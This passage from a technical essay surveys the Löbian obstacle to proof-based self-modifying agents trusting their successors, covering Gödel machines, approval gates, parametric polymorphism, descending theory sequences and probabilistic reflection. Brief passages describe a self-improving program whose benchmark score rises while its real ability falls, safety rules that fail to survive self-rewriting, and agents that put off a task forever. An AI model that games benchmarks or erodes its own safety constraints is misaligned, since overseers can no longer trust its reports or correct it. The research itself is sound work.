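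Several such sentences can be combined into one, so using more of them makes no difference. PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem if its new axioms cover statements about an arbitrary number: for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n). The step from line 1 to line 2 also requires this stronger version when A0 has infinitely many possible actions, as it does with the two registers. So the claim is correct for the version of PA+1 that the agents need.

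Nobody is likely to write a shutdown routine that runs for as long as a Goodstein sequence. Higher up the chain the loss matters even less, since T+1,000 and T+999 both prove Goodstein's theorem and differ only on claims much further from practice. But the example shows that the successor can't prove some real mathematical theorems, and that A1 can't remove this weakness by choosing a better successor from the same chain.

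### The Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a self-improving program that relies on proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) restates how it works. One part of the machine's software works on the task at hand, while another searches for proofs from axioms about the machine's hardware, initial state, environment and rewards. It tries to prove that switching to a certain new program now leads to more expected reward than continuing the search. If the machine finds such a proof, it checks it and hands control to the new program, which may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

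According to Schmidhuber's theorem, every such rewrite is *globally optimal*, meaning that the machine does better by switching now than by waiting for its search to find an alternative. A better program may still exist. As Zhang and colleagues state it, the theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the machine's utility can be expressed formally. But consistency is too weak, and the axioms need to be sound, at least for claims about expected reward. Suppose the axioms include those of Θ, the consistent system that falsely proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will halt, and the environment gives a large reward when the search halts. The machine could then prove that it should stop everything else and wait for the search to halt, and it would wait forever.

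The Löbian obstacle appears when the new program is another Gödel machine with the same axioms. How much reward it collects depends on its later rewrites, which the present machine can't predict. The present machine can prove that the new program will make only rewrites that the axioms prove to be improvements. To conclude that those rewrites will actually be improvements, it would have to assume that whatever its axioms prove is true, which is the step from line 1 to line 2 again. It can still accept a rewrite whose benefit it can calculate directly, such as a faster subroutine that earns a reward before a deadline. But it can't accept one on the grounds that its successor is a careful reasoner of the same kind, which is the argument we would most like it to use.

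Schmidhuber also argued that a single proof of the required theorem covers all later rewrites, because expected reward already takes their effects into account. This is true of any proof the machine finds in a sound system, but Löb's theorem limits which proofs exist.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 still rewrites itself but no longer requires proofs. It rewrites the code that surrounds a language model, keeps an archive of its versions, and evaluates them on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe this as typical of recent self-improving systems, which have replaced proof with statistical or experimental checks.

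Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't require the system to prove that its successor is reliable, but it gives no guarantee beyond the tasks and conditions of the benchmark. A proof of "for every action b, ..." also covers actions that nobody has tried, provided that the axioms are sound and describe the world correctly.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give a simple example in which a program's benchmark score rises while its ability falls. The benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version of the program solves all ten tasks but always exceeds the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one slow solution fast and replaces another with a wrong answer. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate accepted every update,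 and its assessment of the benchmark score was correct each time. The example involves no deception or self-reference. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

### New theorems about automatic approval

Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle only as related work and do not use Löb's theorem. Their main result is about any gate that always decides whether to replace program p with program q. Suppose a program is successful if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and p outputs 0 on that input. We can construct q so that it runs the gate on p and q, then outputs 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if the gate rejects it. (A theorem of Kleene's, the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs, allows q to use its own code in this way.) The gate therefore either approves a program that is no better than p or rejects an improvement.

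So no gate can approve every improvement and nothing else. The result also holds for gates that make random choices with a limited error rate, and for programs that only have to pick one improvement from a list of proposals. Moser and colleagues admit that the version for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their contribution is mostly to state the problem of automatic approval exactly and work out its consequences, including the falling scores above.

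The construction is self-referential like Gödel's sentence G, since q is good exactly if the gate rejects it. The construction fails under a time limit. A gate that runs every candidate for up to T steps takes more than T steps itself, so a candidate that runs the gate can't finish in time.

A gate that approves only updates proved to be improvements in a sound system never approves a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real ones. Proving that program q is better than program p requires proving that p fails, and p may fail by running forever. Some of these failures have no proof in the system, because a program can list all the system's proofs but no program can list all the cases in which another program never produces the right answer. A gate with this weakness may still approve many successors. The Löbian obstacle is a separate problem that rules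 out a whole style of argument for approving them.

Two other papers from 2026 use Löb's theorem as a premise or as background. Zhang and colleagues cite the obstacle but avoid it, because their programs need only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. They prove that a self-modifying program can reach any source code through a finite series of rewrites, and they conclude that no safety rule written into the source is guaranteed to survive. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. They note that a stricter evaluator limits which rewrites the program makes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a program with a sound proof gate would ever delete its safety rules, but it does show that the gate must protect its own code as well as the safety rules.

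Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, restates Löb's theorem and observes that a consistent reasoning system can't certify all of its own proofs, but adds nothing new about self-verification. His main theorem is that if each new model solves every task that its predecessor solved, then the gains in the share of solved tasks must shrink to zero. This is true because a share can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't show when the gains become small. He also makes a slip in arguing that some logical tasks remain unsolved. He infers that a sentence is unsolved because the model's theory neither proves nor refutes it. The inference works only if proof or refutation in that theory is the only way to solve a logical task, which is doubtful for a language model that can guess.

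### Does the obstacle matter?

A1 acts on proofs in T without any proof that T is sound, so it is unclear why it should demand more from A0 than from itself. A designer could add an exception to A1's rule that approves any successor that uses T and follows the same rule. This exception looks harmless if T is sound, but the designer has to decide which differences between A1 and A0 are small enough for it to apply, and A1 cannot justify extending it to a case the designer forgot. An agent can also trust its successors too easily. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes an agent that puts off an important task forever because it can always justify leaving the task to a later version of itself.

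People seem to avoid this obstacle. They do not reason in one fixed system, and someone who accepts PA will usually accept that PA is consistent too, without feeling that they have changed their mind. A machine could also accept new axioms over time. If a program decides which axioms to accept, and never withdraws one, then another program can list everything the machine will ever accept. That list and its consequences form a formal system, and if the machine can reason about that system in the usual way, Löb's theorem applies to it. A machine that sometimes withdraws axioms escapes this argument, but it also loses the kind of guarantee that made proofs attractive.

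People also rewrite themselves very little. Suppose careful informal judgement approves a harmful change once in a million decisions. The risk of at least one such mistake is about 0.1% over a thousand changes, but over ten million it is almost certain. With formal proofs, the changes all depend on the same assumption, that T is sound and describes the world correctly, so the risk need not grow with every step. This is a good reason to want proofs for a system that rewrites itself constantly, but a weak one for a system that engineers replace twice a year after months of testing.

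Language models raise a more basic doubt, because they are not formal theories. A model can write "my reasoning is reliable" without a contradiction following. While Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were working on the problem, a participant in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) expected the fastest route to general AI to be a huge patchwork of machine learning. This is much closer to what happened than an agent that searches for proofs in PA. Löb's theorem has no direct consequences for a machine-learning system of this kind. It becomes relevant if developers require the system to *prove* that an update is safe before they install it, since the proof must be in some formal system, and the update may include a new version of the component that finds and approves proofs.

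*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, claims that the most straightforward formal model of a self-modifying agent runs into the Löbian obstacle, which suggests that the model is missing something about reasonable self-trust. It does not claim that the obstacle would block AI, though one reader commenting on the draft had understood MIRI's staff to think that anyone who wants to build a safe AI should expect to have to solve the Löb problem first. The difficulty also depends on the details of the model. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

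## Can a proof-based agent approve an equally strong successor?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper later describes two constructions in which agents act only on proofs and still approve an endless sequence of successors. Each replaces the soundness schema with a slightly weaker trust principle. Logicians and MIRI researchers have since proposed several others, but all of them lack some desirable property.

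### A guarantee for κ steps

Parametric polymorphism, one of the two constructions, lets every generation use exactly the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add to PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number, and no axiom fixes which. Call the result T_κ. It has this trust principle for every formula φ:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The subtraction prevents Löb's theorem from making the principle useless. If the principle ended in φ(κ) instead, then taking φ(κ) to be "κ = 0" would give "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves κ = 0, then κ = 0". The conclusion is also true when κ is 0, so T_κ would prove "if T_κ proves κ = 0, then κ = 0". By Löb's theorem, T_κ would then prove κ = 0, and the principle would never apply because it requires κ > 0. With the subtraction, we learn only that if κ > 0 and T_κ proves κ = 0, then κ = 1. Löb's theorem does not apply here because the conclusion,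 κ = 1, is not the statement that T_κ is assumed to prove.

If PA is sound, we can show by induction that T_κ is consistent. When κ is 0, all the new axioms are true, because they begin with "if κ > 0". Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then everything T_κ proves is also true for that value. Now let κ be n + 1. If T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, and n is κ − 1, so the new axioms are true again. The axioms therefore hold whichever natural number κ is, and so does everything T_κ proves about κ.

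Suppose controllers A, B, C and D run the chemical plant at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each may build the next. The controller at step t takes an action only if it finds a proof in T_κ that the plant will then stay safe from step t to step t + κ. If it finds no such proof, it leaves the plant alone, which we assume is provably safe. A can approve B as follows.

1. A checks directly that the plant is safe at step 0 while it builds B. If κ is 0, A has nothing else to prove.
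2. Suppose that κ > 0. B takes an action at step 1 only if T_κ proves that the plant then stays safe from step 1 to step 1 + κ.
3. By the trust principle, the plant stays safe from step 1 to step 1 + (κ − 1), which is step κ.
4. Together with line 1, the plant is safe from step 0 to step κ, as A's rule requires.

B can use the same argument to build C, and C to build D. When κ = 3, A's theorem covers steps 0 to 3. A gets steps 1 to 3 from B's theorem with κ = 2, B gets steps 2 and 3 from C's theorem with κ = 1, and C gets step 3 from D's theorem with κ = 0. When κ = 1,000, A's same theorem covers a thousand generations. This theorem is true for every value of κ, so the plant stays safe forever.

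However, T_κ cannot prove that last sentence, or even that κ > 0. As far as the agents can prove, the guarantee may end after some finite number of steps. The goal also has to divide into steps, which allows "the pressure stays below the limit" but rules out "somebody presses the button at some time". And it isn't clear what κ would mean to a real agent that reasoned about it.

Adding an axiom such as κ > 10 again forces each successor to be weaker than its parent. Suppose that a successor uses κ > 9 to prove φ(κ). The trust principle gives its parent φ(κ − 1) only if κ − 1 > 9, so the parent has to assume κ > 10. Each unit in an agent's known lower bound on κ allows one more level in the chain of weaker successors. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on these problems at MIRI, wrote a 2013 note called *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*.

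In 2014 a contributor to LessWrong tried to remove the finite horizon by letting κ stand for an ordinal, so that an agent could prove that κ is at least ω. The contributor later withdrew the construction. The trust principle requires κ − 1, but ω has no immediate predecessor. Fallenstein worked out another version with ordinals, which allows goals whose deadline the agent sets later, because a countdown from ω begins with the choice of a finite number. But every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends, so this version doesn't give an agent a proof that the chain goes on forever.

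### Theories that each trust the next

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction uses a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …. In its simplest form, Tₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Exactly one sequence fits this definition, which looks circular because each theory refers to the next and the sequence has no last member to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents the proof, which is by Will Sawin with contributions from Fallenstein.

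However, the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one, so that "T₁" becomes "T₂" and so on, gives a proof in T₁. T₀ can verify this, so it proves that if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ does too, since 0 = 1 contains no indices to change. T₀ also proves that if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. T₀ therefore proves "if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

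The repair makes the axioms of Tₙ apply only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. For any particular n, PA can confirm this condition by calculation. But PA can't prove that *every* n meets it, since that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. Raising the indices is now legitimate only if all the conditions hold, so T₀ can no longer complete the argument.

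However, T₀ can prove that if every n meets the condition, a contradiction follows. It therefore proves that some n doesn't meet the condition, and so that set theory is inconsistent. This makes T₀ similar to Θ from the first section, which is consistent but proves that an endless search will halt. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents can trust their successors completely, but the theory they reason with is false.

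In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes joint work with Paul Christiano that avoids this by requiring less trust. Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Tₙ can prove that n codes no such proof, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. No theory in the sequence proves its own consistency, so this doesn't violate Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

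The proof that T₀ is consistent is rather neat.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. The axiom of Tₙ then has a false condition, so Tₙ proves no more than PA. Going backwards, Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
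3. So ZFC proves: if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. Turned round, if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
4. Now step outside ZFC, and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. A finite calculation shows this, so ZFC proves it, and by line 3 ZFC proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC is inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. T₁ must then also be consistent, since otherwise T₀ would have proved something false about T₁ that a calculation could refute. The same argument applies to each later theory. The added axioms are therefore all true, and every Tₙ is sound.

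If a theory is consistent, its proofs that something never happens can be trusted, and this argument about Tₙ₊₁ can be carried out in Tₙ. An agent that uses Tₙ and aims to keep something from ever happening can therefore approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded calculation can settle whether the world still exists at time t.

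The successor is still weaker, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. But the loss is small. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by an ordinal, and Fallenstein points out that these ordinals can't rise along the sequence and can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectures that they all have the strength of PA. None of the theories proves Goodstein's theorem, so the agents don't lose it along the sequence. Each Tₙ adds to PA a true sentence of the form "no number passes this test", which isn't enough to prove the theorem.

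### How much trust an endless chain can carry

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had already shown that such sequences of sound theories exist. According to Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, the three also showed that if a program can list the theories and the theories are consistent, PA cannot prove the general statement that each one proves the next consistent. In Fallenstein's sequence, each theory has to do its own check, and the numbers to check get longer.

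Could a sound chain carry more trust than consistency? Logicians use two stronger properties. A *1-consistent* theory never falsely proves that a search will halt, so its theorems like "every alarm eventually gets an answer" are also true. A *2-consistent* theory also never falsely proves that a condition always holds from some time on, as in "from some day on, the pressure never exceeds the limit".

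The answer is yes for 1-consistency, because a program can list a sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the next 1-consistent. But Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no program can list such a sequence for 2-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh then found that, for sequences too complicated for any program to list, the answer depends on how one writes the sequence in arithmetic.

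Agents can't use those complicated sequences. If each agent is a program that computes its successor, one can list their theories by simulating the agents. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem therefore applies to every endless chain of such agents, however clever the first one is. The theories in such a chain can't all be sound if each proves the whole soundness schema for the next.

Agents that fully trust their successors' theories can put off a task forever. Suppose each agent in a line either presses a button or builds the next agent after proving that somebody will press it. An agent that fully trusts its successor's theory can reason that the successor will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will, so the button gets pressed either way. If every agent finds this proof in time, each leaves the button to the next, and nobody presses it.

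Albert Visser found a sequence in which each theory proves every instance of the schema for the next. Łełyk and Walsh reconstruct it using a search for a contradiction in set theory, as in the guarded sequence above. The theories are consistent but not 1-consistent.

### Reflection in higher-order logic

These constructions extend PA, which is far from what engineers use. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar moved the problem to HOL4, a proof checker for higher-order logic, which quantifies over functions and properties as well as individual objects. They implemented a tool that takes a sentence φ and produces a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ", which HOL4 then checks.

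Higher-order logic can't prove by itself that φ is true if φ is provable, unless it also proves φ. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that there is a *large cardinal*, an infinite set so big that standard set theory can't prove it exists. They use this assumption to build a structure inside HOL4 in which all theorems of higher-order logic are true, so φ is true in the structure if it is provable. They then have to show that φ means the same inside the structure as outside it, since "all functions" might otherwise cover fewer functions inside.

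An agent that assumes one large cardinal can trust a successor that doesn't assume it, which is again one step down a chain. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and adapt parametric polymorphism. The agents' proofs assume some unspecified number of these cardinals, and the parent assumes one more than its successor. None of these schemes has come closer to working software. But this one requires us to believe in some extremely large infinite sets before we trust a program to build the next program that controls a valve, and most people's confidence that the valve will stay shut doesn't depend on such sets.

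### Acting on what is assertible

An agent could also keep its axioms and change the rule for when it may act. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) first considers an agent that may act on b if it has proved either Good(b) or □Good(b). This lets it rely on an assistant that reports having found a proof, and on proofs too long to write out. But the agent may prove "Good(b) or □Good(b)" without being able to prove either statement. It may also prove that every instance of a general claim is provable without being able to prove the claim itself, as happens with Goodstein sequences in PA.

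Simply crossing out the outer boxes, which stand for "PA proves", can turn a theorem into a false statement. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the outer boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, which we can write Assert(φ), for "there is a perfect rational justification for φ". It may apply to sentences that contain the word Assert themselves. The main axioms are:

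- if φ, then Assert(φ);
- if Assert(φ → ψ) and Assert(φ), then Assert(ψ);
- Assert("for every n, φ(n)") holds if and only if Assert(φ(n)) holds for every n;
- every axiom of the system is assertible.

The system then proves a trust principle about itself: for every φ, if the system proves φ, then Assert(φ). The proof goes through a derivation line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that modus ponens preserves assertibility.

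This handles both awkward cases. The agent can derive Assert(Good(b)) from either side of "Good(b) or □Good(b)", by the first axiom or by the trust principle. If every instance of a general claim is provable, every instance is assertible, so the claim itself is assertible.

No axiom leads from Assert(φ) back to φ. Weaver thinks such an axiom would be circular, because it would guarantee all justifications, including those that use it. If we run Löb's proof with Assert in place of □, we get as far as "if L is assertible, then φ is assertible" (line 7 of the original). The next line of the original uses the step from □φ to φ, which is not available for Assert.

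The system must also omit the law "A or not A" for sentences that contain Assert. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by the first axiom it is assertible, which contradicts L. So the system refutes L, and "not L" is assertible. Under the law, L is either assertible or not. If it is, then L and "not L" are both assertible, and so is 0 = 1. If it isn't, then L holds, which the system has refuted. So the law would make 0 = 1 assertible.

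Weaver proves, reasoning outside the system, that acting on such proofs is safe. If the arithmetical axioms are true and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, the system does not prove φ, Assert(φ), Assert(Assert(φ)), or φ under any greater number of layers. If A0 acts on a proof of Assert(Good(b)), then A1's trust principle gives Assert(Assert(Good(b))), which has one more layer than A0 needed. So if A0's rule allows at most k layers, A1's must allow k + 1. Weaver's theorem means that *we* can let A1 act on this, but A1 itself never infers that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible.

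In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) also derives the uncomfortable theorem "it is not the case that 0 = 1 is not assertible". In classical logic this would mean that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver reads it constructively, to mean that we can't rule out that somebody is rationally compelled to affirm a falsehood, and he gives this as his reason for not adopting the missing axiom. The 2025 system lets one infer φ after proving Assert(φ), but not after assuming it. This rule resembles the one for □ that the engineers considered, and Weaver admits that it too would be circular if everybody could use it everywhere.

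### Trust without proof, and proofs without modus ponens

An agent may not need to prove its own reliability. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, suggests that trust is a belief about how formulas relate to the world, and that no logic can contain this relation for its own formulas. Every agent that acts on proofs already has such a belief about its own logic L. It can extend the belief to other agents' proofs in L, test it by experience, and change its logic when predictions fail.

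That sensibly describes how people behave, but a commenter asked what the agent would do differently and got no definite answer. If the belief has no effect on the agent's decisions, the agent is the same as the one in the original paper and still refuses to build A0. If the belief does have an effect, the agent in practice reasons in a larger system L′, which trusts L. It can then approve successors that use L but not successors that use L′, and a successor without the belief can't approve any successor of its own. The post's author replied that A1 doesn't need A0 to have the belief, which is true for a single successor but not for a line of them.

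Priest's merged arithmetics, by contrast, seem to allow an agent to prove the whole soundness schema for its own theory. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index page lists a post on the subject from about 2015, *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*. Any such proposal faces two problems. First, Weber objects that the schema is of little use without modus ponens, since A1 still couldn't infer Good(b) from "T proves Good(b)". Second, in a paraconsistent theory, a proof of Good(b) doesn't rule out a proof of "not Good(b)". In a merged arithmetic, for instance, if the plant is safe at some of the merged steps and unsafe at others, "the plant is safe at step t" is both true and false for all of them, so a proof of it doesn't tell the agent whether the plant is actually safe at t.

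### Proving consistency in a weaker arithmetic

Löb's theorem covers theories that contain enough arithmetic, and Bak, in *On the Löbian obstacle*, complains that MIRI's papers gave no reason for considering only theories as strong as PA. Bak suggests using programming languages in which every program halts. One can read the types of such a language as propositions and its programs as proofs, and since every program halts, the resulting logic is consistent. But Bak also asks that the system should *prove* its own consistency, and this does not follow. The proof that every program halts takes place outside the language. If the language contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem applies to it like any other system. (Bak wasn't sure that the requirement was needed.)

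Dan Willard, a computer scientist, found arithmetical theories that prove their own consistency. They replace addition and multiplication with operations that never give a result larger than their inputs, such as subtraction and division. The theories can still express "x times y is z", but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Willard then adds an axiom that states the consistency of the whole theory, including this axiom. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, but adding it to these theories does not.

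Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, n doublings give a number with roughly n binary digits, but n squarings give one with roughly 2ⁿ digits. Gödel's argument requires the theory to prove that certain large numbers exist, namely the codes of proofs about other proofs, and without multiplication the theory can't prove this. Some of Willard's theories keep addition and prove their own consistency for a restricted kind of proof, in which one can't prove a lemma and then use it. Others drop even the axiom that every number has a next number, and they can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs.

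An agent that used such a theory could prove the theory consistent, but that would not be enough for it to approve a successor with the same theory. To use the first section's argument from consistency to safety, the agent needs something like D3, to show that the theory would prove any failure of safety, and something like D2, to combine that proof with the successor's proof of safety. A theory that satisfied all three derivability conditions could not prove its own consistency, so at least one of them fails in Willard's theories. The agent cannot prove the whole soundness schema either, because the five-line collapse needs only D1 and a Löb sentence.

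### Proving consistency one derivation at a time

Since 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov has argued that PA does prove its own consistency, if we state consistency in the right way. He replaces the single sentence "no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1" with a list of sentences "D does not end in 0 = 1", one for each derivation D. PA proves every sentence on the list, and it also proves that a certain procedure finds a proof for each of them.

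Gödel's theorem is about the single sentence, so there is no conflict. Weaver gives a short argument, carried out in PA, that shows how little it takes to establish that PA proves every sentence on the list. If a number g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation confirms this and PA proves it. If g does code such a proof, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. So for every g, PA proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The same argument can be carried out in the false theory Θ about Θ itself. Artemov's own procedure is more informative. It uses a definition of truth that covers sentences up to the complexity of those in D to show that every line of D is true.

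This would help an agent that supervises its successor. Whenever A0 hands over a proof of Good(b), A1 can prove that that proof's conclusion is true, though it could also have done so by reading the proof. To build A0 and leave it unsupervised, A1 needs a statement about all the proofs that A0 might ever find. It would have to infer "for every proof, its conclusion holds" from "for every proof, PA proves that its conclusion holds", and by Gödel's theorem PA can't always make that inference if it is consistent.

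An agent can use parametric polymorphism to approve a successor with exactly the same theory, but only for goals that divide into steps, and there is no proof that the chain of successors will last. If the goal is that something never happens, Fallenstein's sequence gives a sound theory at every stage, and each successor loses very little strength.

| Proposal | What the agent trusts | What we have to assume | What the agent loses |
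|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric polymorphism | a proof of φ(κ), as support for φ(κ − 1) while κ > 0 | PA is sound | goals that do not divide into steps; a proof that the chain goes on |
| Guarded soundness schema | everything the next theory proves | set theory is consistent | soundness, since its theory proves that set theory is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein's sequence | the next theory's proofs that something never happens | ZFC is consistent | one consistency statement per generation; proofs that something will happen |
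| Reflection in HOL4 | proofs that assume one large cardinal fewer | a hierarchy of large cardinals | one large cardinal per generation |
| Weaver's assertibility | that whatever the system proves is assertible | the arithmetical axioms are true | the step from "assertible" to "true"; "A or not A" for assertibility |
| Soundness as a belief outside the logic | proofs in L | L is sound | successors that share the belief |
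| Merged arithmetic | the whole soundness schema | contradictions about large numbers are harmless | modus ponens, and with it any use of the schema |
| Willard's theories | the consistency of its own theory | the weak axioms are true | the theorem that all products exist; the step from consistency to safety |
| Artemov's consistency proofs | each finished proof, once it has seen it | PA is sound | approval in advance |

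## Do probabilities instead of proofs avoid the obstacle?

An agent that acts on proofs needs a step from "T proves Good(b)" to Good(b), and Löb's theorem severely limits when T allows that step. An agent could instead assign a probability to Good(b) and act when the probability is high enough. It would then have to trust its successor's probabilities rather than its successor's proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing, in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning of this kind. Armstrong didn't prove that any such agent tiles.

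### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Suppose a system assigns a probability P(A) to the sentence A and can also reason about P. Armstrong went through Löb's proof, replacing "A is provable" with "A has at least a certain probability". With a threshold of 0.9, the Löb sentence L is equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ", and the theorem's hypothesis becomes "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ".

D1 and D2 have natural counterparts, but D3's counterpart needs a margin. If P(A) ≥ 0.91, the system assigns a probability as close to 1 as we like to "P(A) ≥ 0.9". We can make the margin of 0.01 smaller, but not zero. The proof then goes as follows.

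1. Suppose that P(L) ≥ 0.91.
2. By the new D3, "P(L) ≥ 0.9" has a probability very close to 1.
3. L and "P(L) ≥ 0.9" together imply φ, so P(φ) is at most a tiny amount below 0.91, and therefore above 0.9.
4. By the hypothesis, φ.
5. Without the supposition: if P(L) ≥ 0.91, then φ.

The next step in Löb's proof is to conclude L. But L is the sentence "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ", which also covers values of P(L) between 0.9 and 0.91, and line 5 doesn't cover those. A smaller margin shrinks this range but doesn't eliminate it.

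Armstrong showed with a counterexample that no other proof of Löb's theorem for probabilities can work either. Suppose the system proves that P(A) and P(not A) always add up to 1. It proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it proves that P(0 = 1) is below 0.1. It therefore refutes "P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.5" and so proves "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.5, then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If Löb's theorem held for "has a probability of at least 0.5", the system would also prove 0 = 1. The same argument doesn't work for provability in PA, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent PA can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

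*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows why D3 has a margin. It adds the exact version, "if P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1", to a minimal theory of probability and derives a contradiction. Let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1". If P(λ) = 1, then by the exact principle "P(λ) = 1" also has probability 1, and so does the equivalent "not λ". But λ and "not λ" can't both have probability 1, so P(λ) is not 1. The theory has now proved λ, and whatever it proves has probability 1, so P(λ) = 1, which is a contradiction.

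### A probability function that describes itself

Armstrong's argument assumes that a suitable P exists. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz had just shown at a MIRI workshop that a P with nearly exact information about itself exists. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate.

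They start from a theory T and assign probabilities to sentences. An assignment P is *coherent* if we can give models (mathematical structures that each settle every sentence) weights that add up to 1, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Tautologies then have probability 1 and contradictions 0. If all the models satisfy T's axioms, every theorem of T also has probability 1.

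Next they add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities. Nothing so far connects this symbol with the actual function. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out, a coherent P could assign 1 to φ and 0 to the sentence "P(φ) = 1". No coherent P can meet the requirement we would like to impose, that a < P(φ) < b holds exactly when P assigns 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". To see why, let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". By the requirement, P(G) < 1 holds exactly when P assigns 1 to "P(G) < 1". Since G is equivalent to that sentence, P(G) < 1 holds exactly when P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

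The solution is to keep only one direction. The *reflection principle* is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.3, P assigns probability 1 to "P(φ) is between 0.29 and 0.31", and to the same claim for every narrower interval around 0.3. But P need not assign probability 1 to "P(φ) = 0.3". In some of the models behind P, the expression "P(φ)" can stand for a value that differs from 0.3 by an infinitesimal, a nonzero amount smaller than every positive fraction.

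The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Let 𝒜 be the set of coherent assignments that give T's theorems probability 1. For each Q in 𝒜, let f(Q) be the set of assignments in 𝒜 that give probability 1 to every sentence of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true when the symbol P stands for Q. We want a Q that belongs to f(Q). Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if 𝒜 is compact, 𝒜 and every f(Q) are nonempty and convex (mixing two members gives another member), and f has a *closed graph*. The last condition means that if Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and assignments taken from f(Q₁), f(Q₂), … approach R, then R belongs to f(Q).

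The graph is closed because the intervals are open. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Qₙ(φ) from some n on. From that point, the assignments from f(Qₙ) give the interval sentence probability 1, so R does too. If the intervals included their endpoints, Q(φ) could equal a while every Qₙ(φ) was slightly below it. The interval sentence would then be false of every Qₙ, and R might give it probability 0.

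### A probabilistic Curry sentence

To see what happens to Curry's paradox here, let φ be a claim that has probability 0.1, doesn't mention P, and is neither proved nor refuted by T. Let C be a sentence equivalent to "if P(C) ≥ 0.9, then φ".

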